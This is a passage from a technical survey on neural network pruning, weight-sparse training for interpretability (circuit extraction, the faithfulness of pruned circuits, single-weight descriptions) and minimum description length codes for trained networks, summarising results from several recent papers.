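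Their method chose how many weights to keep in each matrix. In LLaMA-2-7B at 90% sparsity, it kept 42% of one matrix in an early MLP block and 0.1% of one in a late attention layer. But these figures describe an adapted network, which can perform well with a tenth of the weights even if the original network used the other nine tenths.

### What the averages hide

Pruned models can keep a good perplexity and still fail when they generate text. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (2026), a study of mixture-of-experts models, found that deleting a random half of one model's experts improved its perplexity on held-out code from 5.38 to 4.82 but reduced the share of coding problems it solved by 57.9 percentage points. The paper's explanation is that when researchers measure perplexity, the model always continues from the correct preceding text, so its own mistakes never build up.

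Pruning can also damage long reasoning. *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long–Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) reports that a pruned model lost 1.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 14.0 on the much harder AIME. Its reasoning on GSM8K also grew from 386 to 799 tokens. According to *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026), pruned reasoning models tend to loop and may not settle on a final answer even after reaching the correct one.

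In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) studied the activations of pruned models using sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a candidate feature. They trained one dictionary on the intact model and another on the pruned model, and counted a feature as surviving if its direction in the first dictionary closely matched a direction in the second.

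Borobia and colleagues found that rare features survived pruning better than frequent ones. One might expect the opposite, since pruning scores average over inputs. When they removed the smallest 30% of the weights of Gemma 3 1B, 76% of the features in the rarest fifth survived, against 15% in the most frequent fifth. Survival fell as firing became more frequent in nearly all of the 17 conditions they tested. They suggest that frequent features share many weights with other features and are therefore easier to disrupt.

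This evidence is weaker than it looks. Two dictionaries trained on the same model from different random seeds shared only 1% to 4% of their features, whereas dictionaries trained on the intact model and the magnitude-pruned one shared 52%. Borobia and colleagues used a single seed as the reference for comparisons with pruned models. If both dictionaries in a comparison also started from the same random values, rare features may have matched because they received few updates and stayed close to those values. Comparing dictionaries that started from different values would test this.

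How well a feature survived pruning was also a poor predictor of how much it affected the model's output. Ablating the 100 best-preserved features changed the predictions of the intact Gemma 3 model by an average of 0.695 nats of KL divergence, compared with 0.696 for the 100 worst-preserved. At 30% sparsity, Wanda preserved more of this model's features than magnitude pruning did, but left it with a worse perplexity, 822 against 333.

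### Super weights

A single weight can also matter more than thousands of larger ones. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight of Llama-7B to zero. Perplexity rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70% to 35%. This "super weight" was not the model's largest. When they kept it and deleted the 7,000 largest other weights, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

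The super weight is in the matrix that writes an early MLP block's output to the residual stream. It multiplies an activation that is already unusually large, producing an enormous value in one coordinate of the stream. That value stays the same size through the later layers, whatever the prompt. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al.) had already described such values, some 100,000 times larger than other activations, and found that they act as constant bias terms.

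Removing the super weight shrinks the enormous value by 75% and makes the model favour common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model assigns "cold" a probability of 81%, while the damaged model's top prediction is "the", at 9%. Yu and colleagues then restored the enormous value while leaving the weight at zero, but accuracy recovered only to 50%, so the weight must also act in other ways. Making the super weight somewhat larger slightly improved accuracy. Performance apparently depends on this weight being large, but not on its exact value.

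Yu and colleagues find super weights by running a single prompt and looking for an MLP block whose output matrix has a spike in both its input and its output. The positions of the two spikes identify the weight. Most of the models they examined had no more than three super weights, and none had more than six.

Standard low-rank approximation can lose a super weight. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) reports that restoring the super weight of LLaMA 2 7B takes a rank of at least 1,500. A layer without a super weight gave similar results, so the difficulty is not specific to super weights.

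In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the deletions. They used the positions Yu and colleagues had published for five models and chose the two largest weights for five others. The table shows three models from each group. ARC-Easy is a science test with four options per question.

| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
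|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 at published positions | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 at published positions | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 at published positions | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 largest | 12.21 → 12.21 | 76.8% → 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 largest | 9.51 → 9.51 | 74.5% → 74.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 largest | 24.08 → 24.04 | 85.9% → 85.8% |

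Deleting the largest weights of OLMo-1B raised its perplexity 3,663-fold, but deleting those of Qwen2.5-1.5B had no measurable effect, even though they are larger (1.20 against 0.83). Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the damage is not universal among language models. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that the largest weights are often dispensable. They did not look for activation spikes in the last five models, so those models may have super weights elsewhere.

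Spikes alone are not sufficient evidence of a super weight either. *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025) applied the spike method to several mixture-of-experts models and found candidates in all of them. Deleting the candidates left every model coherent except Qwen3-MoE, whose three super weights belonged to the same experts that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had identified earlier. Some spikes that occurred with the original demonstration prompt disappeared when averaged over 100 varied prompts.

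Subramanian and colleagues also trained only the supposedly critical weights of OLMo-1B and kept the rest fixed. Accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 61% to about 25%, which is chance, whether they trained 100 weights or 8,192. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix raised accuracy from 61% to 64%, though they ran this control with only one seed. LoRA, which adjusts a whole matrix by adding the product of two thin ones, reached 69%. They argue that changing a critical weight in isolation breaks its relationship with the fixed weights around it.

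Most of the trained weights cannot have been super weights, since Yu and colleagues found at most six in any model. The paper also describes the selection inconsistently, in one place as a ranking by size and in another as a search for activation spikes. The result shows that a weight's importance to the finished model does not make it a good target for further training, but it does not show which property of these weights caused the collapse.

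### Concentrated and distributed circuits

How many small weights can be removed from a network depends partly on how it was trained, even when the learned algorithm is the same. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, networks with 256 neurons in the first hidden layer learned addition modulo 31 using a Fourier circuit. Adam with an L2 penalty produced a concentrated circuit, in which about 84 neurons had outgoing norms below a tenth of the layer's average. These neurons received small gradients, so the penalty shrank their weights. Rescaling the gradients to the same size for every neuron produced a distributed circuit in which no neuron was nearly unused.

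The researchers measured the spread with an effective neuron count, (Σa)²/Σa², where a is the norm of a neuron's outgoing weights. The count is 256 if all the norms are equal and 1 if only one neuron has any outgoing weight. It was about 154 for the concentrated circuit, which had 99.8% test accuracy, and about 254 for the distributed one, which had 97.6%. They then deleted neurons in different orders without retraining.

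| Order of deletion | Measure | Concentrated | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest outgoing norm first | Share removed before accuracy falls below 90% | 62% | 20% |
| Random | Average accuracy while deleting up to 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Largest outgoing norm first | Average accuracy while deleting up to 80% | 33% | 58% |
| Most damaging first | Neurons removed before accuracy falls below 50% | 23 | 61 |

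The smallest neurons could be safely ignored in the concentrated network, but not in the distributed one. The distributed network was more robust to every other order of deletion because it relied less on any single neuron. The size of a circuit found by pruning therefore depends partly on the optimiser. In a language model with 30 million parameters, Adam with an L2 penalty left 24% of the MLP neurons nearly unused, while AdamW left 0.9%.

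Neurons that a network barely uses for its current task can still help it learn the next one. The concentrated network learned subtraction in 640 epochs (passes through the training data), while the distributed network took 1,540 and a new network took 1,410. In separate runs, removing the nearly unused neurons before training on subtraction left accuracy on addition unchanged but increased the time to learn subtraction from 652 epochs to 1,204.

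## Are the weights of a network trained to be sparse easier to understand?

Researchers can limit the number of nonzero weights during training, so that the network has to learn its task with few connections. Pruning, by contrast, removes weights after the network has learned its task with all of them. If each neuron connects to only a handful of others, a person may be able to follow the computation one weight at a time.

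### Training with almost every weight at zero

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code in this way. At every step, AdamW updates all the weights, and the training procedure then sets all but the largest entries of each matrix to zero. For example, a matrix with the entries 0.80, −0.05, 0.30 and 0.02 that keeps half of them would become 0.80, 0, 0.30 and 0. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its entries, which falls from 1 over the first half of training and ends at about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

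A weight set to zero can become nonzero again, because AdamW still computes an update for it. But it starts every step from zero, so it stays nonzero only if a single update makes it larger than the smallest surviving weight. Gao and colleagues suspect that their method tries too few patterns of zeros. The method also leaves many neurons dead, even though it avoids reducing any neuron to fewer than four nonzero weights.

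The models also have mild activation sparsity. They keep only the largest quarter of the activations at each layer of neurons and wherever a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. A separate dense table predicts the next token from the current one alone, so the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow each other.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a model with dense weights but sparse activations, in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block are active at a time. A language model described each neuron and then used the description to guess which passages activate it. Its guesses were right 87% of the time, against 61% for a dense model with the same loss. But each neuron could still connect to every coordinate of the residual stream. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight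 sparsity* argues that the advantage of sparse weights is that they guarantee few interactions between features and no interference weights.

### Finding the circuit for a task

To measure how easy their models are to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of Python code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could do it.

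The search chooses which nodes to keep. A node is one neuron, one channel (coordinate) of an attention head's queries, keys or values, or one channel of the residual stream at a point where a component reads or writes it. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Each node has a mask, a trainable number that a step function turns into "keep" or "remove". Removed nodes are frozen at their average activation over the pretraining data. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to reduce the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes kept. Since a step function has zero slope almost everywhere, gradient descent uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead.

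Finally, the procedure picks the number of nodes at which the task loss is 0.15. This is the loss of a model that always gives the right continuation a probability of 0.86.

Gao and colleagues found that, at any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. When they removed the circuits' nodes and left the rest of the model intact, performance on the tasks collapsed.

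Counting edges favors sparser networks. They have fewer edges between any given set of nodes, so the count can fall even if the circuit has just as many parts. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found that circuits in vision transformers pruned after dense training had 3 to 9 times fewer weights than those in the dense model, but slightly more nodes.

Networks trained to be sparse do better in this respect. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, replicated the method with two-layer models trained on simple stories, and measured circuit size by the number of nodes. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the third task, predicting whether a sentence ends in a full stop or a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

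### Closing a string, one edge at a time

The first circuit that Gao and colleagues explain in detail closes strings. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works as follows.

1. The embedding of the opening token, which is either (" or (', writes to the residual stream. Double and single quotes use different channels.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP block read these channels. One is a quote detector, which is positive for both kinds of quote. The other is a quote classifier, which is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones.
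3. An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. Its query at the last token is a positive constant, so the last token attends mostly to the opening quote.
4. The head copies the classifier's value to the last token, where a positive value favours a closing double quote and a negative one favours a single quote.

Suppose the detector gives the opening quote an attention score of 5 and each of 20 other tokens a score of 0. The softmax, which turns scores into shares of attention, then gives the quote e⁵/(e⁵ + 20), or 88%, so the attention head passes on the classifier's value almost unchanged.

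Gao and colleagues tested the claim that the query is constant by fixing it at one value across all the pretraining text. This raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, whereas setting the query to zero raised it by 0.000147. The constant therefore accounts for over four fifths of the query's effect on the loss, including on text unrelated to the task.

The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the model, of which the circuit uses 9. This gives some hope that a person could find such a circuit by following the weights, without knowing the task in advance. The other two circuits that Gao and colleagues worked out by hand have more edges. The attention channels that track whether a variable is a set or a string have 100. The circuit that counts nested brackets has 283, and parts left out of its simplified description add another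 1,217. Gao and colleagues chose all three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

The bracket circuit provides the best evidence that these explanations are right. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to call for two closing brackets. If the model relies on this average, it should make errors on long lists. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10 tokens. The intact model did fail on long nested lists. Unmatched brackets in a comment also made it close a flat list with two brackets. Dense models of similar ability failed on the long lists too.

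Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability, and one of their experiments shows its limits. They replaced each node's activation with one of two values to test whether the node works as a simple on/off signal. Among models with the same total number of parameters, those with more nonzero weights had larger circuits, but these circuits were generally less impaired by the replacement. Making a network sparser can therefore leave fewer parts to explain but make each part harder to summarise.

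### Does the pruned circuit do what the model does?

Drori found the circuits easy to interpret but argued that they often misrepresent the model. The masks are trained to get a task right, and many combinations of nodes in a large network can do this once everything else is frozen.

Drori tested this with a nonsense task. The pruned model had to continue prompts such as "when rita went to the woods," with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. About 30 nodes were enough to bring the loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for the nonsense answer. The ordinary version, in which the answer is "she" or "he", took about 10 nodes. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed more nodes, but pruning still produced a small circuit for a behaviour that the model had no reason to learn.

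Even on sensible tasks, the circuits differed from the model they came from. In the intact model, one head attended strongly from the last token to the name. In the pruned model, the same head attended to every token equally, and the circuit worked only because the remaining value channels responded almost only to names. Some nodes also changed meaning, such as one that was positive for male names in the intact model and negative for female names in the circuit.

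A further test used prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". A model can predict the pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's. The two rules agree whenever the names differ in gender, as they did in all the prompts used for pruning. When both names had the same gender, the unpruned model was still right 81% of the time, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning search 100 times from different starting masks, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting pruned models used only the second rule and got the same-gender prompts wrong.

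One cause is normalisation. Removing nodes shrinks the residual stream, so the last normalisation layer amplifies whatever remains, and a few nodes can then have the effect of many. When Drori fixed the normalisation at the intact model's scale, the circuits became much larger. They also generalised better to same-gender prompts in the bigger of two models, but worse in the smaller one.

These findings apply less directly to Gao and colleagues' circuits than to Drori's own. Drori froze removed nodes at zero because this usually gave smaller circuits than freezing them at their averages, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. With averages, the circuit for the pronoun task would have needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues did use averages, but concede that their circuits would still fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing. This test requires, among other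 things, that the circuit keep working when the removed nodes take values from other, randomly chosen inputs.

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but whether sparse training is also flawed remains open. Nobody has yet repeated the 16-fold comparison with a pruning method that passes a stricter test. A reply to Drori's post suggests letting an adversary choose which of the supposedly irrelevant nodes to remove, since removing all of them at once can hide effects that cancel each other out. Bushnaq and colleagues apply the same principle in their standard for unused parts.

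### One description for one weight

A circuit shows what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do other things elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore asked whether a short description can predict when a single weight matters across all the text a model was trained on. For each weight, they collected the passages where deleting it changed the model's predictions most, taking enough passages to account for 90% of the total KL divergence. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions of these passages. Each was a short Python function that returns true or false at every position in the text, such as one that checks whether the current token is *import* or *from*.

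To score a description, they compared the loss of four versions of the model: L₀ with the weight intact, L₁ with the weight deleted everywhere, L₂ with the weight present only where the description is true, and L₃ with the weight present only where it is false. Then

recovery = 1 − (L₂ − L₀)/(L₁ − L₀),

inverse = 1 − (L₃ − L₀)/(L₁ − L₀).

Recovery is the share of the weight's effect that returns when the weight is active only where the description applies. Inverse is the share that returns when the weight is active everywhere else. A good description has high recovery and low inverse, so the score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. Suppose the four losses are 2.0000, 2.0010, 2.0001 and 2.0008. Recovery is then 0.9, inverse is 0.2 and the score is 0.8, which passes the threshold of 0.75.

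A description that is true everywhere would get a perfect score, with a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore reject any description that is true at more than half of the positions. This limit is loose, because a description that is true at 45% of positions can pass if three quarters of the weight's effect falls there.

They applied the test to a sample of nonzero MLP weights from four models: one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models, a sparse and a dense model from Drori, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model. The table gives the percentage of these weights whose best description passed. For the last column, they scored each description on ten more pieces of text and counted it only if its average score was reliably above the threshold.

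| Model | Same text as the description | New text | Robust over ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The gap between sparse and dense models grows as the test gets stricter. In Pythia-70m, about half of the variation in scores came from the choice of text, compared with 10% to 15% in the sparse models. Changing the language model that writes the descriptions moved the absolute figures by up to about 30 percentage points, but the four models ranked in the same order with all four describers.

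Individual weights within a neuron can also be described. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds mainly to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights, some of which matter for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit ones. A neuron in Drori's sparse model responds to verbs of speech, such as "called" and "shouted". Some of its weights activate it on those verbs, and others suppress it on verbs of thinking.

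Even so, 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model have no robust description. The test may be part of the reason. The Python functions look at a few neighbouring tokens, so they cannot easily express "inside an open string" or "refers to a person", and a weight that matters only in such contexts fails the test. Measurement noise also hides the smallest effects. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights whose deletion changed the loss by at least 0.0001 nats had a robust description.

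The size of the effects also complicates the comparison with dense models. Many weights in a dense model contribute to each function, so few of them have an effect that large, and the test has less signal. The low scores show that single weights are the wrong unit for explaining a dense network, but the network could still have simple parts of another kind. Methods that split its matrices into components are designed to find such parts.

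### What sparse training costs, and whether it explains dense models

For a given total number of parameters, making a model sparser raises its pretraining loss. Gao and colleagues could offset this by widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed, which lowered the loss and made the circuits smaller. More training text also lowered the loss, but generally made the circuits larger.

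Their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, which scattered nonzero weights do not form. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that multiply such blocks perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for all the others. Training also computes gradients for all the weights that will end up as zero.

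Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still lists both this limit and the cost of training as open problems. Gao and colleagues do not expect weight-sparse models to be as capable as the best dense ones, so the method will be most useful if it can reveal something about dense models.

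Gao and colleagues' first attempt to relate sparse models to dense ones uses "bridges", which translate between the activations of a dense model and those of a sparse model trained alongside it. There is one bridge before every attention and MLP block. The training loss encourages runs that start in one model and finish in the other to match the dense model's predictions. A researcher can then change one interpretable channel in the sparse model and use a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. When Gao and colleagues changed a quote-type channel from "double" to "single", the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. The effect was weaker on a second task, predicting a colon after "while True". They tested two hand-picked channels in a four-layer model and call the results preliminary.

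In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead make a dense model sparse after training. They replaced each of the 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small with the product of two sparse matrices, then fine-tuned the nonzero entries. The resulting model had 26.8 million nonzero weights and a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a weight-sparse model that they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights. Their method used 21 million tokens of text, not counting the text OpenAI had already used to train GPT-2, while training from scratch used 2.9 billion.

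Circuits from the two models were about equally good on two of four tasks. On the other two, removing the circuit from the model trained from scratch barely reduced its performance, and sometimes improved it. This is a poor result for sparse training, but the experiment did not closely replicate the work of Gao and colleagues. About a third of the weights in this model were nonzero, it had no activation sparsity, and Yan and colleagues ranked its nodes by an estimate of their effect instead of learning masks.

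A sparse model trained from scratch might also solve a task differently from the dense model it stands in for. Gao and colleagues found that the same tokens are hard to predict for their sparse and dense models, about as consistently as for two dense models trained from different random seeds, and that both kinds fail on long nested lists. This suggests that the sparse and dense models solve tasks similarly, but the evidence is indirect because models can make similar mistakes through different mechanisms.

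Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse transformers to predict steps in simple logical proofs and compared their circuits. The most important groups of connections in a dense model's circuits overlapped with those in a model with 75% of its weights at zero by 0.163 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.155 for a random baseline. At other levels of sparsity, the overlap was above chance.

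The overlap in attention heads between the same two models was 0.666, but many heads had tied scores, and the procedure broke ties by the order in which the heads are stored. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028. We can't tell from either figure whether the two models use the same algorithm, because networks can carry out the same steps with different heads and connections. In the examples that Sheng and Fu drew out in full, the dense and sparse models followed the same broad path from input to answer through different components.

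## How many bits does it take to describe a trained network?

A count of nonzero weights leaves out their positions and how precisely their values must be stored, and a full description of a sparse network needs both. Description length measures the number of weights, their positions and their precision together, in bits.

### Codes and probabilities

A code gives each possible message its own string of 0s and 1s. Suppose four messages have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and their strings are 0, 10, 110 and 111. No string is the beginning of another, so a receiver can split a long sequence back into messages without separators. Each string has length −log₂ p, where p is the probability of its message. The average length is 1.75 bits, compared with 2 bits for strings of equal length.

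For any probability distribution over messages, some code describes a message of probability p in about −log₂ p bits. Conversely, if a receiver can always split a stream of encoded messages back into the individual messages, then 2^(−length), summed over all possible messages, is at most 1. These values therefore behave like probabilities, so choosing a code amounts to choosing a distribution.

A language model's cross-entropy loss is a code length, and dividing it by 0.693 converts it from nats to bits. The 67-million-parameter model from Bushnaq and colleagues has a loss of 2.71 nats, so it can encode text in about 3.91 bits per token.

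This figure assumes that the receiver already has the model. Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, proposed choosing the model that makes the whole description shortest, including the description of the model's own parameters. In a two-part code, the sender describes the model first and then uses it to describe the data. The total length is

L(model) + L(data given the model),

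and the minimum description length (MDL) principle prefers the model with the smallest total. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates the trade-off with curves fitted to a set of points. A polynomial of higher degree passes closer to the points, so its errors take fewer bits to describe, but it has more coefficients to write down. The shortest total usually belongs to a fairly simple curve that misses most points slightly.

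### Norms as code lengths

To describe a weight in a finite number of bits, we have to round it, say to the nearest multiple of t. Suppose the sender and receiver agree in advance that the weights follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The probability of a rounded value w is about t times the height of the bell curve at w, so its code length is

log₂(σ√(2π)/t) + 0.72·w²/σ² bits.

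The first term is the same for every weight. The second term, summed over the network, is the squared L2 norm times a constant. Hinton and van Camp pointed out that weight decay is therefore a crude form of MDL, with σ and t fixed in advance. If the loss is the average cross-entropy over N examples, an L2 penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² corresponds to σ² = 1/(Nλ). For example, λ = 0.0001 and 50,000 examples correspond to a typical weight size of about 0.45.

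A Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails, does the same for the L1 norm. If the average absolute value is b, the code length is

log₂(2b/t) + 1.44·|w|/b bits.

*Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) accordingly treats regression with an L1 penalty as a form of MDL. The table gives the code lengths of three weights when σ = b = 0.1 and t = 0.001.

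| Weight | Gaussian code | Laplace code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 bits | 7.6 bits |
| 0.2 | 10.9 bits | 10.5 bits |
| 0.5 | 26.0 bits | 14.9 bits |

Halving t adds one bit to the code length of every weight, so we can compute a code length from a norm only after choosing the precision. Both codes use almost 8 bits for a weight of exactly zero, so we need a different code to shorten the description of a network with many zeros.

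### The cost of saying where the weights are

Grünwald and Roos describe such a code for a related problem, choosing which of m input variables a linear model should use. The sender first describes how many variables the model uses, k, and then which of the possible sets of that size it is. This takes

log₂(m + 1) + log₂(number of ways to choose k items from m) bits.

The same code works for the nonzero entries of a weight matrix. Describing the positions of 1,000 nonzero weights among 1,000,000 takes about 11,400 bits. Listing the 1,000 positions separately would take nearly 20,000 bits, because a list also specifies an order that the receiver doesn't need. If each value takes 8 bits, the values add 8,000 bits.

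| Matrix with 1,000,000 entries | Bits for positions | Bits for values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0 | 8,000,000 | 8,000,000 |
| Half the entries zero, scattered | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| 1,000 nonzero, scattered | 11,400 | 8,000 | 19,400 |
| 1,000 nonzero, filling one row of 1,000 | 10 | 8,000 | 8,010 |

Scattered positions cost more than the values in the very sparse matrix, while a single full row costs almost nothing to locate.

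Suppose that adding the matrix to a model the receiver already has saves 0.1 bit per token of text. After 194,000 tokens, the total saving equals the number of bits needed to describe the scattered sparse matrix. A dense matrix that saved as much per token would need 80 million tokens. Grünwald and Roos say that choosing a code that favours sparse models only expresses a hope that a few variables will already predict reasonably well, so someone can use such a code without believing that the true explanation is sparse.

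### Noisy weights

If the whole network uses one rounding width, a weight that could take almost any value needs as many bits as one that has to be exact. Hinton and van Camp called this "a terrible waste of bits". In their method, the sender and receiver agree in advance on a Gaussian distribution P for the weights, and training finds a separate Gaussian Q for each weight, with mean μ and standard deviation s. The network runs on weights sampled from Q. A wide Q takes few bits to describe but makes the predictions noisier, so training minimizes the expected total number of bits for the weights and the prediction errors.

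The cost of a weight is the KL divergence of Q from P. If P has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, it equals

log₂(σ/s) + 0.72·(s² + μ² − σ²)/σ² bits.

If σ = 1 and μ = 0.5, the weight takes 2.8 bits to describe when s = 0.1 and 6.1 bits when s = 0.01. If μ = 0 and s = 1, Q is the same as P and the weight takes 0 bits. The unused weight w₂ in the two-weight network would end up with these values, so this code length, unlike a norm, depends on the data.

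This number of bits looks too small, since the sender has to send a definite value. The "bits-back" argument explains the difference. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace it to Wallace in 1990. Here is the argument for the weight with μ = 0.5 and s = 0.1, rounded to the nearest 0.001.

1. The sender uses a string of random bits to pick one value from Q. This takes about 8.7 bits on average.
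2. The sender describes that value with the code based on P, which takes about 11.5 bits.
3. The sender describes the errors that the network makes with the chosen weights, and the receiver uses them to reconstruct the correct training outputs.
4. The receiver, who now has the same training data, runs the same training algorithm and obtains the same Q. From Q and the chosen value, the receiver works out the random bits.

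The random bits could have been any other message the sender wanted to deliver. Of the 11.5 bits sent, 8.7 can therefore carry something else, which leaves a net description length of 2.8 bits. A smaller rounding width raises the 11.5 and the 8.7 by the same amount, so the net length no longer depends on it.

Hinton and van Camp tested the method on one task, predicting how effective each of 525 peptide molecules is from 128 measurements. They trained a network with 521 weights on 105 of the molecules. On the other 420, its squared error was 0.286 times that of always guessing the average, compared with 0.317 with carefully tuned weight decay and 0.967 with no penalty. They called the results preliminary.

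However, the network with the shortest total description did no better than guessing the average, and all its weights were equal except for the output bias. Hinton and van Camp called this "a serious embarrassment" for MDL or for their way of describing weights. They reached the better network by first counting the description length of the weights at a twentieth of its proper value, then gradually raising that fraction.

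The method also treats the noise in each weight as independent of the noise in the others. In the version of the two-weight network where only w₁ + w₂ matters, suppose the sum must be accurate to within a standard deviation of 0.1. With σ = 1 and means of zero, independent noise requires 3.1 bits per weight, or 6.2 in total. If the noise in one weight could cancel the noise in the other, the total would be 3.1 bits, because only the sum has to be precise. Hinton and van Camp knew that their method overestimated the description length in such cases, and expected training to favour solutions in which the noise was nearly independent.

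### Describing the labels instead of the weights

A prequential code transmits the training labels instead of the weights. The sender has a set of inputs and their labels, and the receiver has only the inputs. They agree on an architecture, starting weights, a training algorithm and a random seed. The sender encodes the first few labels with a uniform code, and both sides train the network on them. The sender then encodes the next few labels using the network's predictions, both sides train again, and so on. At the end, the receiver has all the labels and can train the same final network as the sender. The code length is the total loss of the successive networks, each measured on labels it had not yet been trained on.

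A coin shows the idea with a single parameter. Suppose the predicted probability of heads before each toss is (heads so far + ½)/(tosses so far + 1). Four heads in a row then get probabilities of 1/2, 3/4, 5/6 and 7/8, so encoding them takes 1.87 bits in total. Someone who knew from the start that the coin always lands heads would need 0 bits. The difference between the prequential length and the length under the final model is called the regret.

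After eight heads in a row, the regret is 2.35 bits, so doubling the data added about half a bit. In general, the regret of a well-behaved model with k parameters grows as (k/2)·log₂ n for n data points, a rule reviewed by Grünwald and Roos. At 50,000 data points, that would be 7.8 bits per parameter. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, point out that deep networks usually satisfy none of the conditions behind the rule. One condition is that different parameter values give different functions, which is false when a network is degenerate.

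Blier and Ollivier compared several codes for the training labels of two ten-class data sets, 60,000 handwritten digits (MNIST) and 50,000 small photographs (CIFAR-10). The table gives each code's length in kilobits, including the description of the network, and the network's accuracy on test images. Lengths given as lower bounds cover only the weights.

| Code | Digits | Accuracy | Photographs | Accuracy |
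|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the ten classes | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | > 8,600 | 98.4% | > 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Two-part, compressed weights | > 400 | 98.4% | > 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Variational (noisy weights) | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

The paper's text gives slightly worse figures for the variational code, such as 24.1 kilobits and 95.5% accuracy on the digits, but the ranking of the codes is the same. Both two-part codes took more bits than a plain list of the labels, even with compressed weights. The prequential code averaged 0.07 bits per digit and 0.9 bits per photograph, compared with 3.3 bits for the uniform code.

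Training with noisy weights minimises the variational code length directly, so its poor result surprised Blier and Ollivier. They suggest that the optimisation may not have reached the minimum, or that independent Gaussian noise may be a poor description of the weights that fit the data. They tested several choices of P and doubt that the choice of P was the cause.

Prequential codes also waste bits. A large network predicts badly when it has seen few labels, and the extra bits used to encode those early labels stay in the total. On the photographs, the best network's predictions beat the uniform code after 1,000 labels, but its total code length took 5,000 labels to match the uniform code's. Blier and Ollivier shortened the code further by switching between models as the data accumulated.

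### Does the regret measure what the weights contain?

Blier and Ollivier interpret the regret as the amount of information that the trained weights contain about the labels. The receiver starts without the trained network and ends up with it, so the extra bits must account for the network, even though every bit of a prequential code describes a label rather than a weight. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) turned this intuition into a theorem.

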